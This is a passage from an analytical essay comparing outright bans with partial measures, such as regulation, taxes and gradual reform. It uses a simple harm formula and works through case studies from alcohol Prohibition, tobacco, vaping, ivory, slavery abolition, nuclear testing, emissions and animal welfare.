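A ban often lowers use but raises the harm per use. Illegal sellers don't label their drugs reliably, so users can't tell how strong a dose is, and users who fear arrest may share needles rather than carry their own. A partial measure such as a safety standard can make each use safer but attract more use. Caulkins gives the example of a policy that cuts use by 10% but raises the harm per use by 20%. Since 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, total harm rises by 8%. A policy that makes each use 10% less harmful but increases use by 20% also raises total harm by 8%.

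Suppose that a ban leaves a share s of the original use, at m times the original harm per use, and that regulation leaves a share r at k times the original harm. The ban leaves less harm only if

s × m < r × k

| Policy | Use left | Harm per use | Total harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 20% | 2 | 40% |
| Regulation | 50% | 0.6 | 30% |
| Ban with a smaller black market | 10% | 2 | 20% |
| Regulation that many people evade | 80% | 0.6 | 48% |

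In the first two rows, regulation is the better choice even though it leaves more than twice as much use as the ban. The ban is better if the police can shrink the black market from 20% of the original use to 10%, or if regulation leaves 80% of use.

The test covers only harm, so a full comparison also has to include the benefits that users lose and the cost of enforcement. The multipliers m and k also depend on how much use remains. With the saturating harm curve in the earlier example, the last 5% of use causes 39% of the original harm, so the harm per use is nearly eight times the original average, even if nobody sells anything adulterated.

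The harm that remains also depends on who keeps using. Caulkins and Reuter (1997) point out in *Setting Goals for Drug Policy* that in the United States in the 1980s, surveys showed far fewer people using cocaine while hospitals recorded many more cocaine emergencies. Fewer than 4% of past-year cocaine users said in 1991 that they had sought emergency help because of drugs. Emergencies could therefore rise among a small number of heavy users while a much larger number of casual users quit. Harm per user rose partly because the people who quit had been doing the least damage, which is a good reason to judge policies by total harm.

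How much people keep using a banned product depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Suppose the risk of prison makes sellers double their price. If each 1% rise in price cuts purchases by about 0.5%, users will still buy 71% of the original amount, and sellers' revenue will rise by 41%. If each 1% rise cuts purchases by 1.5%, users will buy only 35%, and revenue will fall by 29%. The economists Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Michael Grossman conclude in *Market for Illegal Goods* (2017, first published 2006) that enforcement against producers can be disastrously expensive when demand responds little to price. A tax that doubled the price would cut use just as much, and the government would collect the extra money that sellers under a ban spend on evading the police. This advantage disappears if sellers also evade the tax.

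### American Prohibition

From January 1920 to December 1933, the US constitution banned making, selling and transporting alcohol, though not drinking it. Nobody recorded illegal sales, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated drinking from its effects, using statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. By their estimate, drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level at first, then rose to 60–70% within several years. It stayed at about that level just after repeal and took roughly another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level. Historians estimate that alcohol cost at least five times as much under Prohibition as before. If both figures are right, Americans were spending over three times as much as before on about two thirds of the alcohol.

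*Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) compares states, allows for other influences, and estimates that constitutional Prohibition reduced deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking often causes, by 10–20%. The raw death rates suggest a larger effect. They averaged 7.3 per 100,000 people a year under Prohibition and 11.5 in the other years from 1900 to 1997. Several authors compared a year such as 1915 with one such as 1925 and credited Prohibition with a fall of almost half. But Dills and Miron found that the death rate had started falling in 1908 and had almost reached its low point by 1919, the year before the ban. An earlier paper, *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999), concludes that the ban had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it.

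Dills and Miron also found that the bans many states had introduced before 1920 did little. Some were very weak. Alabama, for example, let every citizen import two quarts of spirits every fifteen days. In *Did Early Twentieth‐Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?*, Law and Marks (2020) re-examined the state laws using better data on when enforcement began and which counties were already dry. They counted deaths from disease as well as deaths from accidents and other results of bad decisions, and found that prohibition significantly reduced mortality.

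Prohibition made each drink more dangerous. Bootleggers bought industrial alcohol and redistilled it, and in the mid-1920s the federal government responded by requiring manufacturers to add large amounts of methanol, a poison that is nearly impossible to remove. Estimates of the resulting deaths range from 1,600 to 11,700 a year. *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) compares deaths from 1933 to 1936 in American cities that allowed alcohol again after repeal with deaths in those that stayed dry. Where alcohol became legal, deaths from accidents other than car crashes fell by 11.6%, or about 3,300 a year. The paper attributes this mainly to fewer poisonings, though the category also includes other causes, such as lightning strikes. It finds no clear effect on murders.

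But the infant deaths caused by repeal seem to outnumber the poisonings it prevented. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2021), *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, found that infant mortality rose by 4.0% in counties that allowed alcohol and by 4.7% in neighbouring dry counties, which comes to about 27,000 deaths between 1934 and 1939. Jacks, Pendakur and colleagues, *Later-life Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, found that people born in states that had legalised alcohol had 3.3% higher mortality late in life. Prohibition may therefore have reduced the total damage to health even though it made each drink more harmful. If drinking fell to 65% of its earlier level, the harm per drink would have had to rise by about 54% to cancel the benefit.

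A heavy tax might have done better than the American ban on alcohol. In 1917, during a grain shortage, Denmark taxed aquavit so heavily that the price of a bottle rose more than tenfold. Danes cut their drinking by about three quarters within two years, and deaths from chronic alcoholism fell to about a sixth of their earlier number. Wartime shortages probably helped, but the tax seems to have cut drinking more than the American ban did, and it didn't lead people to drink methanol.

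### Cigarettes in South Africa and Australia

South Africa banned the sale of all tobacco and vaping products from 27 March to 17 August 2020, as part of its Covid lockdown. Filby, van der Zee and van Walbeek (2021) explain in *The temporary ban on tobacco sales in South Africa* that researchers who favour ending tobacco sales usually want smoking to be rare and good help with quitting to be available first. The government had not prepared for either. In an online survey in June 2020, Filby and colleagues found that about 9% of smokers had quit. Of those still smoking, 93% had bought cigarettes during the ban, at prices averaging three and a half times the pre-ban level.

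Surveys differ widely in the proportion of smokers who quit during South Africa's tobacco sales ban. In van Walbeek, van der Zee and Filby (2020), *Back to Normal?*, 16.7% of 3,766 respondents said they had quit during the ban, and slightly more than half of those had relapsed by early October. The respondents had agreed to a follow-up survey, so they may have been unusually interested in quitting. *Quitting behavior during the tobacco sales ban in South Africa* used a broadly representative national survey. According to IT-Online, it found that 7% of people who had been smoking in 2017 quit during the ban and that 70% of the quitters relapsed after it ended. About 2% of established smokers stayed off cigarettes both during and after the ban.

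Producers also found a way around the ban. From May the government let factories make cigarettes for export, and companies shipped more to neighbouring countries than people there normally smoke. Corné van Walbeek told Bhekisisa, a health news organisation, that many of these cigarettes had probably come back across the border or never left. The trade association for local manufacturers denied that its members had profited from the ban. If van Walbeek is right, the export exemption let illegal sellers get legally made cigarettes and avoid excise tax, which isn't charged on exports.

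The ban worsened an existing illegal trade in cigarettes. The University of Cape Town's *Special Communication in Tobacco Control laments South Africa’s regression in tobacco control* (2025) reports that smaller manufacturers began hiding part of their production from the tax authorities in the early 2010s, when the government was dismantling its enforcement units. Illegal trade has cost the government more than 100 billion rand in tax since 2002. The ban was sudden, lasted twenty weeks and took place in a country that could barely collect its cigarette tax, so it is weak evidence of what a carefully prepared ban would do elsewhere, but stronger evidence that most smokers will keep smoking if someone will still sell to them, even at a much higher price.

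In Australia, smugglers have taken over much of the tobacco market even though tobacco is legal. Official estimates put the black market at 80% of nicotine consumption in 2025. They imply that legal consumption had fallen by about two thirds since 2017, while illegal consumption had grown more than ninefold and pushed up the total. Excise tax adds well over a dollar to the price of each legal cigarette, so a smuggler can charge half the legal price and still make a large profit. Tobacco tax revenue fell from about 16 billion Australian dollars in 2019–20 to about 7 billion in 2024–25.

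Using more nicotine doesn't necessarily mean more harm, however, because the estimates include vapes. Between 2019 and 2022–23, the share of Australians who smoke daily fell from 11.0% to 8.3%, and the share who vape rose from 2.5% to 7%. Total harm from nicotine may well have fallen even as people consumed more of it. If so, the black market has cost Australia a lot of tax revenue and caused a wave of arson attacks on shops, but hasn't yet undone the decline in smoking.

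High taxes and weak enforcement probably both contribute to black markets, since a higher tax makes smuggling more profitable and so requires more enforcement. Many economists blame Australia's high taxes for its large black market. Britain also taxes cigarettes heavily, but its government estimates that the illegal share of the market fell from about a fifth in 2000 to about a tenth two decades later, as customs officers and police worked together against smuggling. The South African researchers blame weak enforcement and deliberate evasion for their country's illegal trade, and reject the tobacco industry's claim that excessive taxes made it inevitable.

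### Weaker cigarettes and replacement chemicals

In the 1960s and 1970s, health officials in Britain and the United States encouraged smokers to switch to cigarettes with less tar and nicotine. Companies measured tar with a machine that took a standard puff once a minute. By this measure, the average American cigarette fell from about 38 milligrams of tar in 1954 to about 12 in the late 1990s. But people smoke to get nicotine, so they took deeper or more frequent puffs, and many covered the tiny filter holes that let in air to dilute the smoke. According to TobaccoTactics' *Harm Reduction*, a page by University of Bath researchers who monitor the industry, the companies' own research had shown that smokers would compensate in these ways, and the companies concealed it.

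In *Cigarette tar yields in relation to mortality from lung cancer*, Jeffrey Harris and colleagues (2004) followed more than 900,000 American adults for six years. Smokers of very low-tar, low-tar and medium-tar filter cigarettes had about the same risk of dying of lung cancer. Only smokers of unfiltered high-tar cigarettes had a higher risk. In the test's terms, officials expected k to be around a third, but it was about one for people moving from medium-tar to low-tar cigarettes. The Institute of Medicine adds that filter and low-tar cigarettes led more people to smoke and raised the average number they smoked each day, so r also went up.

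Low-tar cigarettes are an unusually bad case. In a review cited by the Institute of Medicine, the psychologist Robert MacCoun found that people usually take only slightly more risk when a product becomes safer, so they keep most of the gain. They seem not to change their behaviour at all when they can't notice a safety measure, or when it only makes an accident less damaging. In Scotland, researchers tried to reduce injuries from pub fights by serving drinks in glasses that crumbled instead of shattering, which seems very unlikely to make anyone fight more. Needle exchanges don't seem to increase drug use either. These measures leave people with what they wanted, whereas low-tar cigarettes took away some of the nicotine, which smokers could easily get back.

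Companies can also obey a rule completely without reducing the harm much. Bisphenol A, or BPA, is a chemical in hard plastics, can linings and receipt paper that acts like the hormone oestrogen. When governments restricted it and customers began to avoid it, manufacturers often switched to bisphenol S or bisphenol F, which have similar structures. *Bisphenol S and F* (Rochester and Bolden, 2015) reviewed 32 laboratory and animal studies of these replacements. On average, bisphenol F was about as potent as BPA in mimicking oestrogen and bisphenol S about a third as potent, and both had other hormonal effects. These findings don't establish how much the replacements harm people, but they give reason to doubt that a product is safer because it is labelled "BPA-free".

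The European Union restricted BPA in receipt paper from January 2020, and paper makers' use of bisphenol S, a related chemical, rose sharply as the date approached. Governments may eliminate BPA this way, but that is only a partial measure if the whole family of chemicals is harmful. The EU's later ban on BPA in food packaging therefore also covers other bisphenols that regulators have classified as hazardous. Five countries proposed restricting all PFAS at once to prevent the same kind of substitution. Restricting a whole family prevents this, but it also covers some chemicals that may be harmless, which is partly why the EU now has so many exemptions to consider.

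### Vaping

Vapes give smokers nicotine without burning tobacco, so smokers have less reason to compensate than they did with low-tar cigarettes. Peter Hajek and colleagues randomly gave 886 people at English stop-smoking clinics either a vape or products such as patches and gum, along with counselling (*A Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes versus Nicotine-Replacement Therapy*, 2019). A year later, 18.0% of the vape group had stopped smoking, against 9.9% of the others. Among those who had stopped, 80% of the vape group were still vaping, while 9% of the other group were still using their patches or gum. Vapes therefore helped more people stop smoking but left more of them using nicotine. This is why people who want to eliminate only cigarettes often disagree about vapes with those who also want to eliminate nicotine addiction.

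The other main worry is that vapes attract young people who would never have smoked. Suppose vaping does a fraction v of the harm of smoking. A smoker who switches completely avoids 1 − v of that harm, and a new vaper who would otherwise have used nothing adds v. One switch therefore offsets (1 − v)/v new vapers, which is 19 if vaping does 5% of the harm of smoking and four if it does 20%. Nobody knows the true value of v, because few people have vaped for more than about fifteen years.

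The balance is even more sensitive to whether vaping leads to smoking. If v is 5% but one in ten new vapers goes on to smoke because of vaping, one smoker's switch to vaping offsets the harm to fewer than seven new vapers instead of 19. Samir Soneji and colleagues (2017) pooled nine studies of teenagers and young adults who had never smoked. About 30% of those who had tried vaping later tried a cigarette, against 8% of those who hadn't. The gap remained large after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. But teenagers who try vapes are probably more willing to try cigarettes anyway, and researchers can't fully adjust for that.

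Trends in smoking suggest that if vaping leads some teenagers to smoke, the effect is small compared with whatever is driving smoking down. The share of American high school students who had vaped in the past month rose from 1.5% in 2011 to 27.5% in 2019, while the share who had smoked fell from 15.8% to 5.8%. By 2024, vaping had fallen to 7.8% and smoking to 1.7%. If vaping had turned large numbers of teenagers into smokers, smoking should have risen, or at least fallen more slowly, while vaping was growing. Even so, more than a quarter of students were using an addictive product in 2019, and many of them would probably never have smoked.

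TobaccoTactics is more cautious about vapes because many people use them alongside cigarettes, which brings much less benefit than switching, and because tobacco companies have promoted newer products for use where smoking is banned. The history of low-tar cigarettes makes that suspicion reasonable. But the evidence that vapes help people stop smoking doesn't depend on the companies, and Hajek's trial was publicly funded. The case for allowing vapes seems strong for adults who already smoke. Rules on marketing and sales to children can reduce the number of young people who start vaping, but if the rules make vapes much less appealing to adults, some adults will go back to cigarettes.

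### The ivory sale

A limited legal trade can help illegal traders. Governments banned the international ivory trade in 1989 to protect elephants, but in 2008 they let four southern African countries sell about 100 tonnes of stockpiled ivory to China and Japan. Supporters hoped the sale would lower prices and make poaching less profitable. But it could also have made poaching more profitable, by making ivory respectable to new buyers and letting dealers hide poached tusks among legal stock.

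In *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, Solomon Hsiang and Nitin Sekar (2016) tested how the 2008 ivory sale affected poaching, using records of dead elephants found by rangers across Africa. The share killed by poachers jumped after the sale, and Hsiang and Sekar estimated that poaching rose by about 66%. Seizures suggest that smuggling out of Africa rose by about 71%. They also checked other possible causes, including rising incomes in China and Japan and the growing Chinese presence in Africa, and found no similar jump in these in 2008.

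The statisticians Fiona Underwood and Robert Burn reanalysed the carcass data and disagreed with Hsiang and Sekar, who had averaged across sites without giving more weight to those where rangers found more carcasses. A handful of deaths at one site could therefore count as much as hundreds at another. Underwood and Burn used a model that allowed for this and found a gradual rise in poaching, with no sudden change after the sale. Hsiang and Sekar defended their result. A gradual rise would fit growing Chinese demand at least as well as it fits a single sale, so it remains doubtful that the sale caused the increase. But neither analysis gives any sign that legal ivory drove poachers out of business. China closed its legal domestic market at the end of 2017, so Chinese shops can no longer pass off poached ivory as part of the legal stock.

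### When bans work better than limits

Many bans cause so little trouble that people forget about them. *Legalization, Decriminalization, and Other Alternatives to Prohibitions That Create Illegal Markets* (Caulkins, 2025) cites American bans on lawn darts and on walk-behind lawn mowers whose blades keep turning after the user lets go. Nobody smuggles dangerous mowers, because a safe one cuts the grass just as well. Where demand is weak enough, a government may not need a ban. Since 1978, the United States has required labels identifying transfusion blood that comes from paid donors. Hardly anyone wants blood with that label, so the market for it has practically disappeared.

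Many users of nicotine, alcohol and heroin are addicted, so a ban on any of these drugs will leave substantial use unless users have a good substitute. The order in which governments restrict products therefore matters a great deal. Banning cigarettes while vapes stay legal leaves smokers a less harmful substitute, but restricting vapes while cigarettes remain on sale pushes people towards the more harmful product, as the American flavour restrictions appear to have done. Methadone similarly gives heroin users a legal opioid that is much safer than street heroin, though many stay dependent on it.

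A ban is also harder to enforce if the product is easy to hide. During Prohibition, smugglers preferred whisky to beer because it packed more alcohol into each bottle. Caulkins shows that bans don't always make drugs stronger, although critics of drug bans often claim they do. The cannabis that American police seized before 2000 never averaged more than 5% THC, the main intoxicant, while legal shops now routinely sell cannabis above 20% and extracts as strong as 90%. Unless the rules limit strength, legal companies competing for customers can raise the harm per use just as smugglers do. Quebec, for example, allows cannabis but bans products with more than 30% THC.

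A legal market can hide an illegal one when inspectors can't tell the two products apart. A carved tusk looks the same whether the elephant died naturally or a poacher shot it, so a complete ban has an advantage for ivory. With cigarettes, governments can make the legal product recognisable by requiring tax stamps or special packaging. Legal Australian cigarettes come in drab packets with large health warnings, while many smuggled ones come in ordinary branded packets. Dealers have still sold them fairly openly, so Australia's problem is more that officials haven't closed enough of the shops selling illegal cigarettes than that they can't identify them. Banning legal cigarettes wouldn't help close those shops, and it would bring the illegal dealers more customers.

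Caulkins proposes requiring legislatures to commission an assessment of the likely illegal market before they pass a new ban, much as developers have to assess the environmental effects of a new road. The assessment would have to estimate both s and m, and it could be badly wrong about either. But it would improve on the summary of Britain's assessment of its tobacco law, which gives no figure for illegal trade.

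## Whether partial measures lead to elimination or delay it

Besides preventing some harm now, a partial measure can change the chance of eliminating a technology or practice later. Some people think partial measures lead to elimination because they win supporters, set up inspectorates and give companies a reason to develop substitutes. Others think they delay it by ending the abuses that made people angry, making the practice respectable and giving owners and workers a stake in the reformed version.

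The Montreal Protocol, which began with a promise to halve CFC use and ended with a ban, fits the first view well. But even a measure that delays elimination can be worth having. Suppose that elimination would come in T years without the measure, and that the measure cuts the yearly harm h by a share c at once but delays elimination by d years. The total harm is hT without the measure and (1 − c)h(T + d) with it, so the measure reduces total harm if

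d < cT/(1 − c)

If elimination is 40 years away, a measure that cuts annual harm by 20% is worthwhile if it delays elimination by less than 10 years. A measure that halves annual harm is worthwhile if the delay is less than 40 years. A measure that prevents elimination altogether eventually increases total harm, but if elimination was never going to happen, any cut is a gain. Much of the disagreement about partial measures is therefore about how far away elimination is and how long a measure would delay it, neither of which anyone can observe.

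### Why being nearer an ideal need not be better

Even if eliminating a harmful technology would be best, a step towards elimination is not necessarily an improvement, as the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). An ideal outcome usually has to satisfy several conditions at once. They showed that if one of these can't be met, meeting all the others is in general no longer the best choice.

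Consider two rival countries with x and y weapons, and suppose that the danger of war is

x² + y² + 4(x − y)²

The first two terms stand for accidents, and the third for the temptation to attack a weaker rival.

| First country's weapons | Second country's weapons | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 200 |
| 10 | 8 | 180 |
| 10 | 0 | 500 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ideal is for both countries to have none. But if the first country refuses to go below 10, the second should keep 8, because for a given x the danger is lowest when y is 0.8x. If the second country disarmed completely, the world would have half as many weapons and be two and a half times as dangerous.

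The theorem doesn't imply that moving closer to an ideal usually makes things worse. Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston pointed out in 1965 that piecemeal improvement is safe when the part that can't be fixed doesn't interact with the rest. Without the third term in the formula, for example, each country should disarm whatever the other does. Before removing one harmful thing, a government should check whether it was offsetting another that will remain. Restricting vapes while cigarettes stay on sale, for instance, can remove something that was reducing the harm from smoking.

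### Gaus's choice

Political philosophers have had a similar debate about whether reformers should aim at an ideal society or just fix the injustices in front of them. Wiens (2017), in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, traces much of it to the economist Amartya Sen's image of a mountain range in which more just societies are higher points. Sen argued that people can tell which of two points is higher without knowing where the highest peak is. Knowing the peak wouldn't be enough, because societies can fall short of it in several ways, such as in liberty or in equality, and people can't tell from a description of perfection how to weigh these shortfalls against each other.

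The philosopher John Simmons replied that people who only climb may end up on a minor peak. To get higher they would first have to go down, and they need to know where the highest peak is to judge whether the descent is worthwhile. Gerald Gaus, in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), agreed that this matters if the range has many peaks. If it has only one, like Mount Fuji, climbing is enough. But Gaus thought that people know much less about societies very different from their own than about similar ones. Reformers must therefore often choose between fairly certain local gains and a much less certain ideal. He called this decision "The Choice" and generally favoured the local gains.

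Simmons's worry is justified when harm saturates, because a government that accepts only immediate improvements will never move away from full use. Someone who wants to eliminate a single technology also has an easier task than someone designing a perfect society, because the goal of zero use is clear to everyone. But people may not know what life without the technology would be like, as the argument over a world without nuclear weapons shows.

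Räikkä (2017), in *Gaus on Ideal Justice*, argues that reformers can often avoid choosing between eliminating a harm and reducing it. A school can try to end bullying and also handle the cases that still occur, provided it has the money for both. But one of his examples shows how the two aims can conflict. In it, members of a religious sect treat their children badly. One organisation wants to make the treatment a crime, while another persuades the sect to behave better and helps the children. The second has some success, newspapers report it, and public pressure for a criminal law fades. Räikkä suggests that the two organisations should coordinate. That would help with timing and publicity, but it might not bring the pressure back if people were mainly angry about the abuses that have stopped. He sees the same difficulty with refugee camps, since making them more comfortable may weaken the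 campaign to close them.

### A simulation of the two strategies

In *Pursuing social progress*, Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens (2026) used a computer simulation to estimate how much reformers gain or lose by aiming at an ideal. They represented possible societies as squares on a 33 by 33 grid, with similar societies next to each other, and gave each square a value. Each version of the grid had between 1 and 19 randomly placed peaks in value, and the highest peak was the ideal.

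Step-by-step improvers moved to the best of the eight neighbouring squares and stopped when none was better than their own. Ideal-seekers knew where the ideal was and moved to the best of the three neighbouring squares closest to it, even if that square was worse than their own. The researchers released 250 of each type at random points in each of 5,000 landscapes. In a second experiment, they made between 3% and 39% of the squares impossible to enter, to represent societies that can't exist in practice.

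| Result | Ideal-seekers | Step-by-step improvers |
|---|---|---|
| **No obstacles** | | |
| Reached the ideal | 100% | 35% |
| Average final value, as a share of the ideal's | 100% | 73% |
| Steps that led downhill | 17% | 0% |
| Share of the path spent below the starting value | 12% | 0% |
| **With obstacles** | | |
| Reached the ideal | 67% | 31% |
| Average final value | about 79% | 70% |
| Average final value of those that fell short | 37% | 56% |
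| Steps that led downhill | 19% | 0% |
| Finished below the starting value | 6% | 0% |

The 73% includes the improvers who reached the ideal, so those who got stuck in the first experiment must have averaged about 58%. If each step takes a generation, ideal-seekers make things worse for about one generation in six. Hankins and colleagues were surprised that the average value along the path was nearly the same for both strategies. But that average covers only the path, so it leaves out the time ideal-seekers could spend at the ideal afterwards.

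Obstacles hurt the ideal-seekers much more. When 6% of squares were blocked, 98% of ideal-seekers still reached the ideal, but only 39% did when about a third of the squares were blocked. This is partly because an ideal-seeker stopped for good if all three squares in the right direction were blocked, whereas a real campaign might go around them. In a sample of 100 ideal-seekers, 78 reached the ideal, but 32 of those 78 took more than three downhill steps on the way.

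The simulation can't show which strategy works better in actual politics, and Hankins and colleagues don't claim that it does. Its landscapes are random, so the 35% is not an estimate of how often real reformers succeed. In the simulation, everyone agrees on where the ideal is, the ideal never moves, and nobody resists. More importantly for the dispute over partial measures, the values and obstacles stay the same whatever anyone does. Both sides of that dispute believe that one reform makes the next easier or harder, either by building support or by breeding complacency. The simulation shows only that step-by-step improvers can get stuck even if reform has no such effect.

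### Slavery in the British colonies

British abolitionists argued over gradual and immediate measures for decades. In 1787 they decided to campaign against the slave trade rather than slavery itself, which seemed too hard to attack. Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Many abolitionists expected that planters who could no longer buy people from Africa would have to improve their treatment of the people they already held, and that slavery would slowly disappear.

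In 1823 British abolitionists founded a society for the "mitigation and gradual abolition" of slavery, and the government asked the colonies to improve conditions, for instance by no longer flogging women. Most colonial assemblies, which planters controlled, resisted or did very little. The following year Elizabeth Heyrick, a campaigner from Leicester, published *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition*. She argued that gradual plans gave planters time to organise while public indignation cooled, and that abolitionists had let their opponents talk them into caution. She also called on people to stop buying sugar grown by slaves, which they could do without waiting for Parliament.

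Women's anti-slavery societies took up Heyrick's demand, and the one in Birmingham threatened to withhold its donations from the national society. In 1830 the national society dropped gradual abolition as its aim. Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833, after a huge uprising of enslaved people in Jamaica and an electoral reform that removed many of the planters' allies from the Commons. Even this law was partly gradual. It made most of the people it freed work for their former owners as "apprentices" for up to six years, and it paid slaveholders £20 million. Further protests ended the apprenticeships in 1838.

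Heyrick was right that the attempt to make slavery milder achieved little, but its failure may have helped abolition by convincing moderates that the planters would never reform. The ban on the trade is harder to judge. It may have delayed abolition, since slavery continued for another 27 years, but an attack on slavery itself in 1787 would probably have failed, and the campaign against the trade trained a generation of activists. To stop smuggling after the ban, the government made planters register the people they held. The registers showed the enslaved population shrinking in most of the sugar colonies, and abolitionists used this in Parliament as evidence of how deadly slavery was.

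In New York, a gradual law did lead to abolition. Like Britain's tobacco law, the 1799 law applied by date of birth. It freed children born to enslaved mothers from that year on, but only after they had worked into their twenties. In 1817 the state passed a second law that freed nearly all other enslaved people from 1827. But the long transition gave slaveholders time to sell people to the South illegally.

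### The 1963 test ban

In the 1950s and early 1960s, open-air nuclear tests spread radioactive fallout around the world. Scientists found that milk and children's teeth contained strontium-90, which collects in bones, and large protest movements demanded an end to testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a complete ban but could not agree on inspections. In August 1963 they settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

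The treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France kept testing above ground until 1974 and China until 1980. But it didn't reduce testing. To win over his generals and the Senate, President Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests, and both the United States and the Soviet Union carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. Countries did not agree on a complete ban until 1996.

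The protest movement also shrank quickly. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer described how Americans largely stopped thinking about nuclear weapons after 1963. His reasons included the treaty, which made the danger seem smaller and moved the explosions out of sight, and the Vietnam War, which drew activists away. This is fairly good evidence that removing the most visible harm relieves political pressure, but weaker evidence that the partial ban delayed a complete one, since the governments had already failed to agree on a complete ban when the pressure was greatest.

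### Cheap emission cuts

Partial measures can also delay elimination for practical reasons. In *Marginal abatement cost curves and the optimal timing of mitigation measures* (2014), the economists Adrien Vogt-Schilb and Stéphane Hallegatte criticised the usual advice to make the cheapest emission cuts first. Some expensive cuts are also slow to carry out, and a government that postpones them until the cheap ones run out may not have enough time left. Their example was the European Union, which then aimed to cut emissions by 20% by 2020 and by about 75% by 2050. Using only the cheapest options to meet the first target could make the second impossible to meet.

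Suppose a country wants to cut emissions from its coal plants by 20% in ten years and to zero in thirty. Converting a plant to gas is quick and cheap but only halves its emissions. Replacing it with clean power eliminates them, but builders can replace only 4% of the plants each year.

| Plan | Cut after 10 years | Cut after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Convert 40% of plants to gas, then start on clean power in year 10 | 20% | 90% |
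| Start on clean power in year 5 | 20% | 100% |
| Start on clean power now | 40% | 100% |

The first two plans look equally good after ten years, but under the first, builders have replaced only 80% of the plants by year 30, and the rest still burn gas. The country has to start building clean power by year 5, even though it could meet its first target more cheaply without it. In practice the delay might be longer, because the owners of the converted plants would lobby to keep them open long enough to earn back their investment.

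Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte argued that governments should judge a cut in emissions partly by whether it prepares the way for later cuts, not that they should avoid partial targets. Subsidies for solar power were an expensive way to reduce emissions in the 2000s, but they helped manufacturers learn to make panels far more cheaply, which has made it easier to give up coal. A more efficient coal plant reduces emissions at once but doesn't make coal easier to give up.

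### Francione and his critics

The most direct argument over whether reform delays abolition is about farm animals. The law professor Gary Francione wants to end all use of animals and opposes campaigns for better treatment, such as larger cages or less painful slaughter. In *The problems of animal welfare and the importance of vegan education* (2012), he argues that these reforms achieve little. Because animals are property and protecting them costs money, the law protects them only where doing so makes production more efficient. He also thinks that reforms make people feel better about eating animals. Animal charities give awards to meat companies and endorse labels for "humane" meat, and newspapers report on former vegetarians who eat meat again. Welfare laws have existed for 200 years, and people now use more animals than ever.

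Francione accepts some gradual change. He wants campaigners to persuade people one at a time to become vegan, until there are enough vegans to win laws against using animals at all. He estimates that if American groups had spent their money this way since the late 1980s, there would be many hundreds of thousands more vegans.

*The Animal Rights Debate* (Mepham, 2011) reviews a book in which the political scientist Robert Garner debated Francione. Garner replied that reforms are good in themselves, and that Francione was only guessing about what vegan campaigns could have achieved, since animals might have been even worse off. No country had banned using animals for food or medical research, and most people don't accept that animals have nearly the same moral status as humans. But nearly everyone opposes "unnecessary" suffering, and in recent decades people have come to see more of it as unnecessary.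 Mepham sides with Garner and admits to being biased.

The 200 years of welfare laws are weak evidence for Francione's view. Over that time the world's population has grown about eightfold and many people have become rich enough to eat meat often, so the number of farmed animals would have risen enormously with or without the laws. Faunalytics' *Abolitionism And Welfarism* summarises a philosopher's argument that abolitionists who claim that reforms prolong suffering must produce evidence, and that they haven't done so. That seems fair, but people who claim that reforms lead to abolition need evidence too.

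The Austrian activist Martin Balluch, who also wants abolition, argued in *Comment* (2008), published by his animal rights organisation VGT, that bans on fur farming had not merely made production more efficient, since they put farmers out of business. Austria's last fur farms had closed by 1998, and several other countries had banned fur farming. He also doubted that persuasion works. Austrians had been campaigning for vegetarian and vegan diets for 130 years with little effect. Most Austrians already disapproved of eggs from caged hens but kept buying them until a ban took the eggs off the shelves.

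Balluch argued that a reform moves society towards abolition only if it weakens the industry or makes animal products more expensive or harder to get. A ban on cages meets this condition because it raises the price of eggs, but a label that helps farmers sell more meat doesn't. He claimed that Austria's cage ban had cut the number of laying hens by 35%. Francione cited official statistics that showed no such fall, but Balluch said that they still included sheds that farmers had emptied. His own figure came from the egg producers' association, which had an interest in making the ban look damaging.

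Balluch predicted that fur farm bans would keep spreading, and they have. More than twenty European countries now have one, and Poland, one of the largest producers, passed a phase-out law in 2025. But few people buy fur and it is easy to replace, so their spread doesn't show that the same approach would end meat production. Even banning cages has proved difficult. According to Faunalytics' *Investing In Power*, the European Commission promised to ban cages in animal farming and to revise its animal welfare laws by 2027, but by early 2026 it had proposed only limited measures.

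Garner and Francione also want different things. In *Commentary #22* (2011), on his website Abolitionist Approach, Francione asks whether it would be wrong to raise a cow kindly in the back garden, kill her instantly and eat her, and he plainly thinks it would be. Garner has less reason to object, because he defends a right not to suffer "unacceptably" and regards an animal's life as less valuable than a human's. Someone who wants to end suffering may think a well-run farm nearly achieves that goal, while someone who wants to end the use of animals will see it as no progress, and perhaps as complicity.

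### Asking people to cut back or give up

Several experiments have tested whether people respond better to a request to eat less meat or to a request to give it up. *Cut back or give it up?* (Sparkman, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) describes two. In the first, 1,650 Americans each read a one-page opinion article that encouraged them to cut back on meat, encouraged them to stop eating it, or discussed the benefits of walking. According to Faunalytics' *Meeting Meat Eaters Halfway*, people encouraged to cut back reported eating 7–9% less meat five months later, while those encouraged to stop reported eating 2–4% less, which could have been due to chance.

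This is a remarkable effect for a single page, but it didn't hold up in the second experiment, which used a nationally representative sample. Across the whole sample, neither article changed how much meat people ate, although both seemed to reduce it among liberals and among people with more education. *Shifting norms, static behaviour* describes an earlier study in which both kinds of appeal reduced reported meat eating after five weeks, with no significant difference between them. So the evidence that asking for less works better is rather weak.

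In *Reduce by How Much?*, Cameron, Wilks and Jaeger (2023) asked 500 people in Australia, Britain and the United States how much meat they would be willing to give up for a week. The results show why a moderate request may work best.

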